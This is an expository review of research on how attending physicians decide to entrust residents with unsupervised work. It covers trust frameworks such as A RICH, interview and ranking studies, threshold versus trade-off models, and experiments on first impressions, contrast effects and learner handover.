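| Capability | Being able to do the task in varied circumstances and in reasonable time, with a grasp of the whole situation and the ability to work with others | She can do a lumbar puncture in a restless child as well as a calm one, and knows when it would be unsafe |
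| Humility | Knowing one's limits, being willing to ask for help and feedback, and learning from mistakes and from other people | After two failed attempts at the lumbar puncture she stops and calls the attending |

Most of these qualities are broader versions of those in Kennedy's framework. Capability builds on knowledge and skill, reliability on conscientiousness, integrity on truthfulness, and humility on discernment of limits. Humility adds the willingness to ask for help, because a resident who knows she is out of her depth may still hesitate to call, as Chad did.

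Integrity is the most loosely defined of the five qualities. Mayer and colleagues kept integrity and benevolence separate, but ten Cate and Chen put goodwill toward patients under integrity, partly because dictionaries connect integrity with strong moral principles. However, a trainee can have one without the other. A resident may report every finding honestly but have little interest in whether the patient is frightened or in pain, while another may care a great deal but cover up a mistake to avoid upsetting the family. An attending would worry about both residents for different reasons, and a colleague told only that a resident "lacks integrity" wouldn't know which problem to watch for.

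Ten Cate and Chen added agency, which no one in the studies had named as a separate quality. They found it in descriptions of the other qualities and say it can show up within any of them. Supervisors in Kennedy's study, for instance, trusted trainees more when they volunteered their errors and omissions than when they admitted them only if asked. Both kinds of trainee answer truthfully, so integrity in the narrow sense doesn't distinguish them. The difference matters most when the attending is at home and has no reason to suspect a mistake.

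How far readers can rely on the framework depends on how ten Cate and Chen made it. From work published over the previous 15 years, they picked the studies that in their experience had contributed most to the international discussion, rather than every relevant study. That gave them ten studies in 13 publications, six of them based on interviews. Kennedy's study accounts for two of the 13 publications (the other is a 2007 paper on oversight).

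Chen and ten Cate first made separate lists of the qualities and definitions in these studies, but this didn't work well because researchers had used different words for similar things and similar words for different things. Chen then coded the results sections afresh. She took the lead because ten Cate had helped write some of the papers and she had written none. The two refined the themes together, and they acknowledge that Kennedy's four dimensions influenced how they organized them. That influence partly explains why A RICH matches Kennedy's dimensions so closely, so the match shouldn't be counted as a second discovery of the same qualities.

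Another team might well have arrived at a similar list, since knowing one's limits and following through on tasks come up repeatedly in the individual studies. But it could also reasonably have drawn the boundaries between qualities differently, or treated agency as part of the other four. Ten Cate and Chen are wary of turning the five qualities into boxes on a rating form, and would prefer supervisors to make an overall judgment with them in mind.

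### Veterinarians and nurses

In *When to trust our learners?*, Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018) asked two groups of clinical teachers in Utrecht, eight from the medical school and nine from the veterinary school, what information they would need before letting a learner do a task without direct supervision. The doctors started with the example of a lumbar puncture, and the veterinarians with a caesarean section in a cow. Each teacher first wrote down answers in silence for about five minutes. The teachers then took turns adding one item to a shared list until nobody had anything new.

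This procedure stops the most talkative person from steering the group, but it also encourages people to keep adding items. Duijn and colleagues arrived at 21, surely more than any teacher considers before trusting a learner with a task. Some are very concrete. A veterinarian described learners who do a task well if somebody hands them everything, but who need half an hour to organize an injection for a horse. A doctor used the phrase "call when panic" and wanted to be sure that a learner with permission to work alone would still know when to call a supervisor.

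Duijn and colleagues sorted the items into ability, humility, integrity, reliability and adequate exposure. The first four names came from a 2016 article by ten Cate, who also co-wrote this study. The A RICH framework draws on ten studies, including this one, so the study adds useful detail to the framework but can't independently test it.

The researchers added a fifth group, adequate exposure, because several items didn't fit the other four. It covers whether the teacher has personally watched the learner, how often the learner has done the task and under how much supervision, and what colleagues, patients or animal owners think of the learner. These items describe how much evidence the teacher has about the learner, rather than the learner's character or skill.

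The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. Duijn and colleagues put situational awareness, such as remembering to position and comfort the patient during a procedure, under reliability. Two years later, ten Cate and Chen put it under capability. Duijn and colleagues counted talking through each step with the supervisor as integrity, although the teacher they quote valued it as a way to see whether the learner knew what to do. Researchers with time to discuss the categories still disagreed, so two attendings who both call a resident "reliable" may mean different things.

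Nurses name similar qualities. *Preceptors' considerations when entrusting professional activities to postgraduate nursing students* (2023) reports interviews with 16 Dutch hospital preceptors, nurses who supervise students in specialist training. They expected students to be competent, truthful and proactive, to know the risks and how to deal with them, to take opportunities to learn, and to be sensitive in dealing with people. The researchers consider these expectations in line with the five A RICH qualities, though none of the six obviously corresponds to reliability. The preceptors also pictured the student as a future colleague, and knew that their judgment was partly subjective.

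### When the task is teaching

Supervisors mention fewer qualities when the work is less dangerous. In *Entrustment of student supervision to GP trainees*, Gehrke-Beck and Holzhausen (2025) interviewed nine general practitioners in Germany and nine of their trainees about how the practitioners decide whether a trainee may supervise medical students. The practitioners mentioned whether the trainee enjoyed teaching, could teach, knew the subject and had settled into the practice. They did not explicitly mention reliability, integrity or humility.

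The researchers knew about these qualities. They took their first codes from entrustment models and compared their results with the model by Gin and colleagues, which contains all five. This makes the absence more interesting. However, they interviewed only nine practitioners, and they say they can't rule out that reliability and humility influence the decision.

One possible explanation is that these qualities matter less for teaching. The practitioners saw little direct risk to patients. They worried more about exhausting the trainee, and somewhat about students learning wrong facts. Gaps in the trainee's knowledge didn't bother most of them, since the trainee could always ask. Another is that the practitioners took these qualities for granted and so didn't mention them. The trainees were already seeing patients under indirect supervision, so their supervisors had presumably decided that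 they were honest and would call for help.

It is also unclear how much of this was entrustment. Some practitioners simply wanted a break from having a student beside them all week, and sometimes a trainee taught the student because nobody else was free. No interviewee described anyone watching a trainee teach before handing over the job. One practitioner thought doctors needed no training to teach because "that's in our genes".

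### Stated reasons and actual supervision

Interviews can show which qualities supervisors think of when they consider trust, and the answers are fairly consistent. Doctors in several specialties, veterinarians and nurses all mention more than technical skill, which is useful information for a resident who thinks only knowledge counts. But interviews alone can't show that a resident's honesty or humility changed what her attending did.

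Gilchrist and colleagues followed ten pairs of attendings and senior residents on internal medicine wards in British Columbia. They observed each pair on two days about a week apart and interviewed both members, which let them compare what attendings said with what they did. They had recruited attendings with a reputation for adjusting their supervision to the resident, so the link between judgment and behavior should have been easy to find.

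How closely attendings supervised a resident often didn't match how much they trusted the resident. One attending discovered that a resident had delayed important care while working alone overnight, and concluded that the resident was perhaps not as strong as they had seemed. The attending said this hadn't changed the supervision, and the researchers saw no change either. Another attending repeatedly stepped in, at one point treating a patient with a life-threatening condition whom the resident couldn't manage. This attending still called the resident "a very strong clinician" and explained some of the help by the coming weekend, when fewer services would be available.

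In a third pair, the attending did give the resident more freedom, having judged the resident capable and assertive enough to run the team's care meetings. The attending began to arrive late, then stayed in the background, and eventually stopped coming. A couple of days later, the attending checked up and found that some things could have gone better and that the resident could have used support. This was the same resident who had earned credit for asking about the laboratory results.

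## Questionnaires and counts on how skill and character weigh

Attendings say they look for both skill and character, but a resident can be strong in one and weak in the other. Researchers have tried to learn which matters more by counting how often doctors mention each quality or by asking experts to rank the qualities.

At the university hospital in Utrecht, Sterkenburg and colleagues collected questionnaires from 32 attending and 31 resident anesthetists, 58% of those they had approached. They then interviewed ten attendings and ten residents, using short written cases to prompt discussion. They grouped the factors that affect entrustment by whether they concerned the resident, the attending, the clinical context or the task. This grouping identifies what doctors consider, but doesn't measure how much weight they give a resident's character relative to skill.

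Attendings disagreed about how much independence to give residents, particularly those in their second to fourth years, so even attendings in the same department may not agree on what a third-year resident may do alone. First-year residents reported working above the level expected of them, though they thought they were able to, and fifth-years reported working below the level expected of them. Attendings and residents also disagreed about what residents are expected to do and what they actually do. *Assessing supervisor versus trainee viewpoints of entrustment through cognitive and affective lenses* notes that it is still unclear whether trainees and supervisors give the same importance to the same factors.

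### What 535 mentions can and can't show

Choo, Arora and colleagues (2014), in *How Do Supervising Physicians Decide to Entrust Residents With Unsupervised Tasks?*, counted how often each factor came up in Farnan's 2006 interviews about nights on call in Chicago. Two researchers sorted the 535 remarks about trust into categories, and 170 of them were about the trainee.

| Subject of the remark | Mentions |
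|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 39 |
| Confidence or overconfidence | 29 |
| Leadership | 19 |
| Accountability | 18 |
| Familiarity or reputation | 18 |
| Recognition of limits | 16 |
| Honesty | 13 |
| Communication | 12 |
| Planned specialty | 6 |

The paper's numbers are inconsistent in two places. The abstract gives 46 residents and 44 attendings, while the text gives 46 attendings and 44 residents. The abstract is probably right, because its numbers match the percentages in the text (92% of 50 residents and 88% of 50 attendings). The paper also reports a total of 146 remarks about the task, but the two parts of that total add up to 152. These errors don't change the overall findings much. A more important limitation is that Choo and colleagues pooled the remarks of attendings and residents, so their totals can't show whether the two groups gave different reasons.

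Medical knowledge was mentioned three times as often as honesty. That doesn't make it three times as important, because doctors need medical knowledge for every patient, and lying is rare on call. Discharges, transfers and other changes in a patient's care were mentioned 37 times, almost as often as medical knowledge, because doctors constantly have to discuss them.

People also leave out what they take for granted. Someone looking for an apartment will talk about the rent and the light but probably won't mention running water, even though they wouldn't take a place without it. An attending who has never caught a resident lying may say little about honesty for the same reason.

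The count also fits poorly with the paper's own summary. Choo and colleagues write that all participants considered adequate medical knowledge the most important clinical factor in trust. If each of the 90 participants had said so once, there would be at least 90 mentions, but the paper counts 39. Either the summary overstates the agreement or the count leaves out much of what participants said.

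A mention can also count for or against a resident. Attendings took confidence as a sign of real ability, but some took overconfidence as a warning. The table groups both under one heading with 29 mentions.

Whether clinical or personal attributes get more mentions depends on where recognition of limits is counted. Choo and colleagues put it under "clinical attributes", with medical knowledge, rather than under "personal characteristics", with honesty, and counted 92 clinical mentions and 78 personal ones. Moving the 16 remarks about limits to the other category would put personal mentions ahead by 94 to 76. The two researchers both sorted a tenth of the transcripts, and their agreement was 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This shows that they applied the categories consistently, but it doesn't measure how much each remark matters.

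One attending said that residents know more about the patients than he or she does and can spin what they report, which is hard to untangle "unless you treat them like a hostile witness on the stand". This remark is one of the 13 mentions of honesty, and it is a good reason to think honesty matters more than that count would suggest.

Choo and colleagues conclude that trust often has a subjective basis and is frequently independent of objective measures of performance. The interviews fit the first claim, but the analysis had no objective measure of the residents' performance, so it could not show that trust is independent of such measures.

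### Asking experts to rank the qualities

When asked directly how important each quality is, people tend to answer that everything is important. Chang, Chuang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap*, used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds until they agree. Eleven clinical educators in Taiwan scored 130 statements about supervision from 1 (unimportant) to 5 (most important). The researchers treated a statement as settled once its median score was 5 and the scores were close together, and 54 statements met that standard after two rounds.

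The list included awareness of limits, dependability and medical knowledge, along with the resident's personality and the workload during the shift. One statement covered "honesty and humility" together, so an educator who valued only one of them could not show it. But Chang and colleagues intended the list for use in a later study, in which people would have to sort the statements against each other.

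Checklists have the same problem. In *Block versus Longitudinal Scheduling*, the survey in a pediatric emergency department, 30 of 31 attendings ticked the resident's ability as a factor in how much autonomy they offer, 29 ticked the year of training, and 29 how sick the patient was. A tick doesn't show what an attending does when a very able resident has a very sick patient.

Wijnen-Meijer, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2013), in *Essential facets of competence that enable trust in medical graduates*, asked eight Dutch and eight German educators to score 25 qualities from an earlier Delphi study. Each educator had to give exactly five qualities a score of 5, five a score of 4, and so on down to 1. Fürstenberg, Schick and colleagues (2017), in *Competencies for first year residents*, had 202 surgeons and internists at three German medical schools do the same exercise with first-year residents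 in mind. The table gives the resulting ranks for six of the 25 qualities.

| Quality | Rank among 16 educators | Rank among 202 physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing and keeping within one's own limits | 2 | 2 |
| Responsibility | 8 | 1 |
| Scientifically grounded way of working | 1 | 8 |
| Teamwork | 4 | 3 |
| Coping with mistakes | 9 | 6 |
| Active professional development | 3 | 13 |

Knowing one's limits ranks second in both studies, which is probably the most useful result here. Responsibility and a scientific way of working swap ranks. The groups were quite different, though, since the educators in the first study had academic chairs or master's degrees in medical education and the second group included 95 residents. Those residents ranked knowing one's limits fifth, while the department directors and supervising attendings ranked it second. Only about a quarter of the people approached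 took part in the first study, and about a fifth in the second.

An average rank can also hide a sharp disagreement. The German educators ranked responsibility eighth, with an average score of exactly 3. The average and spread that Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues report fit only one set of eight scores, which is three 5s, a 4, a 2 and three 1s. So half of these educators thought responsibility was among the more important qualities, and the other half put it near the bottom.

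Neither ranking shows how honesty compares with skill, because truthfulness and conscientiousness weren't on the list. Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues assume their educators would have scored both highly. That is plausible, but each educator had only five top scores to give, so giving one to either quality would have meant taking it from something else.

Duijn and colleagues asked doctors and veterinarians in Utrecht what they need to know about a learner, and had each pick a top five, with five points for first place and one for fifth. The doctors gave the most points, 31, to whether the learner knows when a task is called for and when it isn't, and 22 to consistent and predictable behavior. Whether the learner will ask for supervision in time got four points from the veterinarians and none from the doctors, although the phrase "call when panic" came from the doctors.

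This doesn't fit well with the two rankings, where limits came second. Perhaps the doctors thought timely calls mattered less than the rest, or saw them as a basic requirement that didn't need a place in a top five. The points don't show which explanation is right, and the two explanations lead to very different decisions about a resident who doesn't call.

### Trade-offs and thresholds

In a trade-off model, an attending weighs a resident's qualities together, so strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a threshold model, a resident must meet a minimum on a certain quality to work alone, however good she is otherwise. An attending can also combine the two, for example by treating dishonesty as disqualifying and trading off the other qualities.

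The table shows how two imaginary attendings might supervise four residents. It uses the five-level scale, on which 2 means the supervisor is in the room, 3 means the supervisor is nearby, and 4 means the resident works without supervision.

| Resident | Attending who trades off | Attending for whom dishonesty rules a resident out |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest | 4 | 4 |
| Less skilled but honest | 3 | 3 |
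| Skilled but made up an examination finding | 3 | 2 |
| Less skilled and made up a finding | 2 | 2 |

The attendings disagree only about the skilled resident who made up a finding. A researcher can therefore learn which model an attending follows only by seeing how the attending treats such a resident, and these residents are presumably uncommon. If an attending has met only honest residents, even years of observation wouldn't reveal which model the attending follows.

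Educators often write as if a trainee must reach a threshold on each quality to be trusted. *Curriculum development for the workplace using entrustable professional activities (EPAs)*, a guide for training program designers, states that a trainee must have every competency a task requires, at the required level, before being given the task. Duijn and colleagues call ability, integrity, reliability and humility conditions that must be met before one person trusts another. These statements describe how trust ought to work or what the word means, and they don't show that, in practice, attendings refuse to trust a resident who falls short on one quality.

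At least one attending in Chicago did not rule out a resident for lacking accountability for patients, although this bothered the attending more than anything else about him. The attending asked him to page every day so that they could go through the patient list together. The resident lost some freedom but kept the rest, which looks more like a trade-off than a disqualification.

Dishonesty may be different, because it's harder to work around. If a resident is clumsy with needles, the attending can come in for lumbar punctures and leave her to do everything else. But if she makes up findings, the attending doesn't know which ones to check and would have to repeat the whole examination, so leaving her on her own saves no work.

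That is a good argument for a threshold, but honesty is a matter of degree. A resident who writes "chest clear" after listening for two seconds is less honest than one who listened properly but more honest than one who hides a drug error. Attendings would have to decide how much honesty to require, and they usually have very little evidence about whether a resident meets that standard. A strict rule also makes a mistaken suspicion very harmful to the resident.

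Common statistical methods can miss a threshold. Colquitt and colleagues found that ability had a stronger separate link with trust in ordinary workplaces than integrity did, but their analysis assumed that more of one quality can make up for less of the other. If nearly everyone in a sample is honest enough, integrity will do little to explain why people trust some colleagues more than others, even if they would all stop trusting a colleague they caught lying.

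### When the more skilled resident is the greater risk

Awareness of limits doesn't fit either model very well, because its importance depends on the resident's skill. In the following invented example, two residents each look after 100 patients at night.

| | Resident A | Resident B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which the resident gets into difficulty | 10 | 5 |
| Difficult cases in which the resident calls | 9 | 2 |
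| Patients left without the help they need | 1 | 3 |

Resident A has 10 difficult cases and doesn't call for help in 10% of them, which leaves one patient without help. Resident B is more skilled and has only 5 difficult cases, but doesn't call in 60% of them, which leaves three patients without help.

To be as safe as A, B would have to call in four of his five difficult cases instead of two. If he kept calling as rarely as he does now, he would have to get into difficulty in fewer than two cases per 100, about a third of his current rate. An hour spent learning when to call would therefore probably help B more than an hour spent on technique. For a resident who got into difficulty only once in 100 cases, better judgment about calling could save one patient at most. No single weight for awareness of limits would be right for both residents.

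The comparison assumes that every call comes in time. If only half do, A has one patient she didn't call about and 4.5 for whom the call came too late, or 5.5 in all. B has three he didn't call about and one late call, or four in all, so he is safer. The two residents are equally safe when about 71% of calls come in time, and A is safer when the share is higher. An attending who lives 40 minutes from the hospital might reasonably prefer B for emergencies that need a second pair of hands, and A for patients who get worse slowly.

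The attending doesn't see this table. She gets nine calls about difficult cases from A and two from B, and she may conclude that A struggles and B doesn't. She has no direct way of knowing about the three cases in which B should have called but didn't. If she judges the residents by how often they call, she will give more freedom to B, who needs more supervision.

### From stated reasons to choices

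Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. Nearly all the evidence above consists of stated preferences, which are still common in newer work. For example, *Factors influencing novice supervisors' trust decisions in postgraduate family medicine training* relies on what 20 supervisors said about themselves.

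It's also hard to tell from real decisions how much weight attendings give to skill and character. Gilchrist and colleagues found on Canadian wards that supervision often didn't follow the attending's opinion of the resident, and a resident may work alone simply because the attending is busy. Qualities also tend to go together, and if most skilled residents in a hospital are also conscientious, you can't tell from its records which quality led attendings to let them work unsupervised.

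An experiment with written cases could test whether attendings trade skill off against honesty or require a threshold of honesty first. The researcher would describe a resident and a patient, vary the resident's skill and honesty independently, and ask attendings how closely they would supervise. The four residents in the table on trade-offs and thresholds would be enough to start with. If attendings gave a more skilled resident an extra level of freedom only when the resident was honest, that would point to a threshold. In 2017, Holzhausen and colleagues called for experiments that change one thing about a trainee at a time, but a published one that varies skill and honesty separately is hard to find. Researchers in Utrecht used written cases to prompt opinions about what matters.

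Such an experiment would need to look at each attending separately. If half of them would never leave the skilled but dishonest resident unwatched (level 2) and the other half didn't care about the made-up finding (level 4), their average would be 3. That is the level the table gives for an attending who trades skill off against honesty, although none of them did so.

Simulations come a little closer to real work than written cases do. In *Vertically integrated medical education and the readiness for practice of graduates*, raters scored Dutch and German candidates on qualities such as knowing their limits, and on how much supervision they would need for various tasks. Nurses rated the German candidates higher on knowing their limits. The German candidates also had higher supervision scores for breaking bad news, but the Dutch candidates had higher ones for solving a management problem. These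 group averages can't show whether raters placed more trust in the individual candidates who knew their limits. Testing that would require comparing each candidate's two sets of scores, preferably with different people giving each set.

Attendings in a written experiment also have to be told that the resident made up a finding, which they would rarely discover on a ward. An attending who answers that he would never leave such a resident alone might leave one alone every week because he doesn't know her findings are invented.

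## Experiments on first impressions and halo effects

Attendings often have only a few weeks with a resident, so many decide early how far to trust her. Several told Choo and colleagues that they judged a resident by her first night on call and the morning after, and that this impression determined how involved they would be in her patients' care from then on. They wanted to know whether she could sort new admissions by urgency, cope with uncertainty, and tell a sick patient from one who wasn't.

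Some attendings looked up laboratory results before rounds and said nothing about them. If a patient's hemoglobin had dropped by 2 grams, which can mean bleeding, one attending waited to see whether the resident would mention it. If she didn't, he brought it up himself and then got more involved.

This is better evidence than a general feeling about someone, because the attending knows the right answer, but it's still only one result. Suppose that 20 of every 100 residents are careless, and that careless residents miss such a result 40% of the time and careful ones 10% of the time. Eight careless residents and eight careful ones will then fail the test, so an attending who concludes that a resident who failed is careless will be wrong half the time. Of the 84 who pass, 12 (14%) are careless, compared with 20% before the test, so an attending who relaxes after a resident passes has learned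 very little.

### Changing a first impression

An early judgment does less harm if the attending is willing to revise it. Timothy Wood and his co-workers in Canada have tested this with videos. In one of their experiments, *Implicit versus explicit first impressions in performance-based assessment* (2023), 45 physicians watched six videos in which a learner started well and got worse, started badly and improved, or stayed the same. Twenty-three rated their first impression and later scored the performance on the mini-CEX, a short form for rating a trainee with a patient. The other 22 filled in only the form, at the end.

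*Adjustment of Assessors' First Impressions Differs by Student Ethnicity* (Steinmann, Otto and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 81 physicians from Rotterdam and nearby hospitals. The physicians watched five-minute videos of students taking a patient's history. They gave one rating when each video was paused after 60 seconds and another at the end. The table shows the average ratings. The two experiments used different scales, so only the changes within each experiment are comparable.

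| Performance | Wood's group: first rating | Wood's group: final rating | Steinmann: first rating | Steinmann: final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good start, poor ending | 5.9 | 3.0 | 7.3 | 4.1 |
| Poor start, good ending | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.2 |
| No change | 6.6 | 6.7 | – | – |

Physicians in both experiments clearly changed their minds, and marked trainees down by more than they marked them up. In Rotterdam, ratings also moved further for students from ethnic minorities. Wood's group had seen the same asymmetry before and suggested that raters are afraid of passing someone who shouldn't become a doctor. The asymmetry may also have arisen because the good trainees in the videos got worse by more than the poor ones improved.

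A first impression can still influence raters after they revise it. In Wood's experiment, learners who started badly and then did well received a final rating of 4.0, far below the 6.7 for learners whose performance didn't change. But some of that gap may be fair, since the bad start was part of the performance. To isolate the effect of the first impression, researchers would have to show raters the same good and bad minutes in a different order.

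Final scores did not differ significantly between the physicians who had stated a first impression and those who hadn't. Stating it apparently neither made raters stick to it nor helped them correct it, although a small effect could easily go undetected in groups of 22 and 23.

### The trainee who came before

Raters also compare a trainee with others they have just seen. Peter Yeates, Kevin Eva and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 41 attending physicians in England and Wales. Twenty of them scored three good performances by first-year doctors, and 21 scored three poor ones. All 41 then scored the same three borderline performances on a six-point scale. The average score was 2.7 from physicians who had seen the good performances and 3.4 from those who had seen the poor ones. The first group gave failing scores to 55% of the borderline performances, and the second group to 24%.

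Researchers call this a contrast effect because the rating moves away from what came before. In UBC News' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012), Eva said that judgments of performance are probably relative in both figure skating and medicine. The article reports that grades were 30 to 100% better after poor performances, depending on the case. The average scores differ by less, about 25%, and percentages don't mean much on a scale that starts at 1.

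Seeing a single earlier performance can change how clinicians judge the next one. In *Relatively speaking* (2015), an experiment with 61 clinicians, a good performance scored 5.0 when it followed a poor one and 4.4 without that comparison. A borderline performance scored 3.0 after a good one and 3.6 otherwise. The clinicians' written comments became warmer or harsher along with the scores, though they covered the same things. This suggests that the clinicians saw the trainee differently and didn't just have trouble choosing a number.

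The evidence from real exams is weaker. In *Are Examiners’ Judgments in OSCE-Style Assessments Influenced by Contrast Effects?*, Yeates, Moreau and Eva analyzed scores from two high-stakes assessments and found patterns that fit a contrast effect, which explained 5 to 11% of the variation in scores. However, strong and weak candidates weren't assigned to their places at random.

*Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) was better controlled. In an exam for 113 third-year students at Keele University in England, examiners scored videos of students in between the live candidates, so different examiners saw the same video after different candidates. On a scale from 6 to 27, videos averaged 19.5 after stronger candidates and 18.9 after weaker ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and it was in the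 opposite direction to a contrast effect.

The candidates at Keele may have been too similar for the effect to appear. Those who came before a video were on average only about 3 or 4 points better or worse than the student in it, whereas the earlier experiments deliberately paired good with poor. The examiners were also trained, and they had instructions for each task and the correct diagnosis in front of them. Attendings on a ward have no marking guide and must look after patients as well. They may supervise an outstanding resident one month and an average one the next. Their situation is closer to the earlier experiments in those respects, but they see each resident for much longer than any of these raters did.

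### Hearing about a trainee from someone else

Attendings in Chicago also asked colleagues and senior residents what a trainee was like. Educators call this sharing of information between supervisors "learner handover," and some programs do it formally.

Shaw, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *How Biased Are You?*, gave 42 attendings and final-year residents in Ottawa a positive report, a negative report or no report about a trainee's earlier performance, then had them score six videos. The average mini-CEX score was 5.97 after a positive report and 5.29 after a negative one, a gap of 0.81 standard deviations, which most researchers would call large. Of the 28 participants who had read a report, 22 correctly guessed what the study was about, but this evidently didn't protect them from the report's influence. Half of the 28 thought the report hadn't influenced them.

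A brief description of a learner can affect how people score them. Seehusen, Kleinheksel and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of One Word to Paint a Halo or a Horn*, told people at a medical education conference that the learner they were about to watch was either "above-average" or "below-average". People told "above-average" gave the learner 15.1 points out of 30, and those told "below-average" gave 12.5.

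But in the experiment that comes closest to an entrustment decision, reports about the resident had no significant effect. In *Does learner handover bias ratings, entrustment decisions, and feedback across repeated encounters* (Humphrey-Murto, D'Aoust and colleagues, 2025), 57 physicians from five Canadian universities watched five videos of the same resident. Nineteen first read a very positive report, 19 read a very negative one, and 19 read none. The physicians filled in the mini-CEX and rated how much supervision the resident needed, from 1 (the rater would have to do the task) to 5 (the rater would not need to be there).

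| Report | Average entrustment rating (1 to 5) | Average mini-CEX score (1 to 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 3.42 | 6.00 |
| None | 3.26 | 5.90 |
| Negative | 3.62 | 6.28 |

Humphrey-Murto and colleagues say their study was too small and needed close to 200 raters per group to detect differences of this size. They are right, but the result still doesn't support the expected bias, because the raters who had read the bad report gave the higher ratings. A rough calculation from the averages and spreads suggests that a positive report raised mini-CEX scores by at most about 0.4 points over a negative one, compared with a gap of 0.68 in Ottawa.

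The first video may explain some of this. The researchers wanted the resident to look average throughout, but raters thought he did well with the first patient, so those who had read that he was weak almost immediately saw evidence against the report. Nine of the 38 raters who had read a report didn't find it credible, mainly because it didn't match what they saw. A bad reputation may quickly lose influence when the attending watches the resident work.

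### Why a fluent trainee can seem honest

A halo effect occurs when one good or bad impression affects how someone judges unrelated qualities. Suppose a resident impresses her attending by presenting a patient fluently and in a sensible order. He may then assume that she follows up blood tests at midnight, though he has never seen her do it. He could rate a hesitant resident lower, even if that resident follows up every test.

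Choo and colleagues report that attendings used language cues early in the rotation to judge integrity as well as ability. Such judgments of integrity are prone to a halo effect, because practice can improve a trainee's presentations without making the trainee more honest. The effect is also harder to correct for honesty than for technical skill, because attendings rarely discover invented findings.

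Researchers often look for halo effects in the correlations between ratings of different qualities. But the qualities themselves may go together, as they may in ordinary workplaces, where ratings of colleagues are also closely linked. A trainee who takes the work seriously will probably both study harder and report more carefully.

In each video in the study by Humphrey-Murto and colleagues, all 57 raters saw the same resident do the same things. Mini-CEX scores and entrustment ratings still correlated at between 0.49 and 0.72 within each video. Differences between trainees can't explain these correlations, so they must come from the raters.

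A correlation between mini-CEX and entrustment ratings doesn't prove a halo effect. If a strict rater gives everyone 3 for skill and 3 for honesty, and a lenient rater gives everyone 5 for both, the skill and honesty ratings correlate perfectly, although neither rater has let one quality influence the other. The mini-CEX and the entrustment scale also overlap in what they measure, because a physician who thinks poorly of a resident's clinical judgment has a good reason to want to supervise in person.

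Researchers could adjust for general strictness by having each physician rate many trainees and comparing each rating with that physician's own average. An experiment would be more convincing. They could film an actor presenting the same findings once fluently and once haltingly, and ask different physicians about each version. Some physicians may take hesitation as a sign that the resident is inventing her findings, which would be an inference (perhaps a bad one) rather than a halo effect. It would therefore be better to ask about something that speech can hardly reveal, such as whether she checks on patients when she said she would. The mini-CEX has a scale for professionalism but none for honesty, so researchers can't use ordinary mini-CEX scores to test this.

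### How much an early impression is worth

In *The Influence of First Impressions on Subsequent Ratings within an OSCE Station*, Wood, Chan and colleagues (2017) tested whether physicians' first impressions are accurate. They showed 23 physicians six videos in which actors re-enacted how six residents had taken a history in an exam. The physicians' ratings after 60 seconds correlated at 0.59 with ratings by experts. That is fairly high for one minute of viewing, but with only six residents the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.90, so the data are consistent with anything from no relationship to a very close one. Physicians who felt sure of their first impression were no less likely to change it than those who didn't.

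Steinmann and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which 60 seconds of video gave the best balance between accuracy and viewing time. A night on call is much longer and includes real decisions, so an attending ought to learn more about a trainee from it than from a minute of video.

How much an attending trusts a resident depends on which patients come in. The resident in the Canadian videos got an average entrustment rating of 3.91 with a woman who was short of breath and 2.84 with a man who had an infection spreading from his kidneys. An attending who had seen only the first case would have trusted him about one level more than one who had seen only the second. Part of the drop may be due to contrast with the strong first video, but an attending who judges a resident on a single night could still reach a different conclusion on another night.

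Attendings also have a reasonable defense for listening to their colleagues. Raters in the handover experiments had to score only the performance on the screen, so a trainee's work last month should not have affected the score. An attending who is deciding whether to go home has to predict how the resident will do all night, and a colleague's month of experience with her is relevant to that prediction. The same shift in opinion can therefore be a bias in a score but sensible in an entrustment decision, provided that the colleague is well informed and isn't just repeating someone else's remark.

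Contrast effects have no such excuse. Last month's intern may have been brilliant, but that doesn't make this month's intern any less safe.

Programs could get some of the benefit of handover without influencing every attending. A participant in *Learner handover* suggested telling only some attendings about a resident's past, particularly those who coach her, so that the others can observe her without preconceptions. If the uninformed attendings have the same worries as the informed ones, the program has much better reason to take those worries seriously.

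### What happens when there is a patient

Most of these experiments measure how physicians rate a recorded performance. The Canadian raters did say whether they would need to be in the room, but they didn't have to stay late if they said yes, and no patient could be harmed if they were wrong to say no. It is unclear whether a half-point difference in ratings would change what an attending does overnight.

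The bias could be larger on a ward. Humphrey-Murto and colleagues point out that people in an experiment may think more carefully than usual, while supervisors at work are often interrupted and have a lot on their minds, which makes them more likely to fall back on earlier opinions. In an earlier study, supervisors said they had given less independence to a resident they had never worked with after hearing something negative about her. This evidence is also self-reported, but it concerns real residents.

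The videos also show every rater the whole performance, whatever the rater thought of the beginning. On a ward, the first impression affects how much the attending sees afterwards. If the first night went well, he checks less often and may not notice when the resident starts to struggle. After a bad first night he checks more and finds more mistakes, including some he would also find in residents he trusts if he checked them as closely. He may also let the resident make few decisions, like the emergency physician who never relaxed his supervision of the orthopedics resident. A physician who readily changes his mind when a video shows him something new could therefore be wrong about a resident for a whole month.

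## Rating records on differences between supervisors

Two attendings may disagree about whether a resident can work a night shift alone because one of them saw her on a bad night, or because one of them doubts every resident. Even anesthetists in the one department Sterkenburg studied disagreed about what a third-year resident may do. Experimenters can show every physician the same video, but attendings on a ward each see a resident with different patients. Researchers therefore collect large numbers of ratings and estimate how much of the variation comes from the residents.

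### Taking a rating apart

In a hypothetical hospital, attendings rate residents on the five-level supervision scale, and the average rating is 3.2. One resident gets a 3, although her ratings are usually 0.4 higher than other residents'. The attending who rated her rates everyone 0.5 lower than his colleagues do, and residents usually score 0.1 lower on this task. Together, these differences produce the 3 (3.2 + 0.4 − 0.5 − 0.1), so a better-than-average resident received a below-average rating. Real ratings always differ somewhat from such a sum, perhaps because the patient was unusually sick.

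Generalizability theory is a statistical method that does this for a whole set of ratings. It splits their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, into shares for the resident, the attending, the task and the remainder. The American College of Surgeons describes reliability as signal divided by signal plus noise. Here the signal is the resident's share, and averaging several ratings reduces the noise:

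reliability = resident's share ÷ (resident's share + all other shares ÷ number of ratings)

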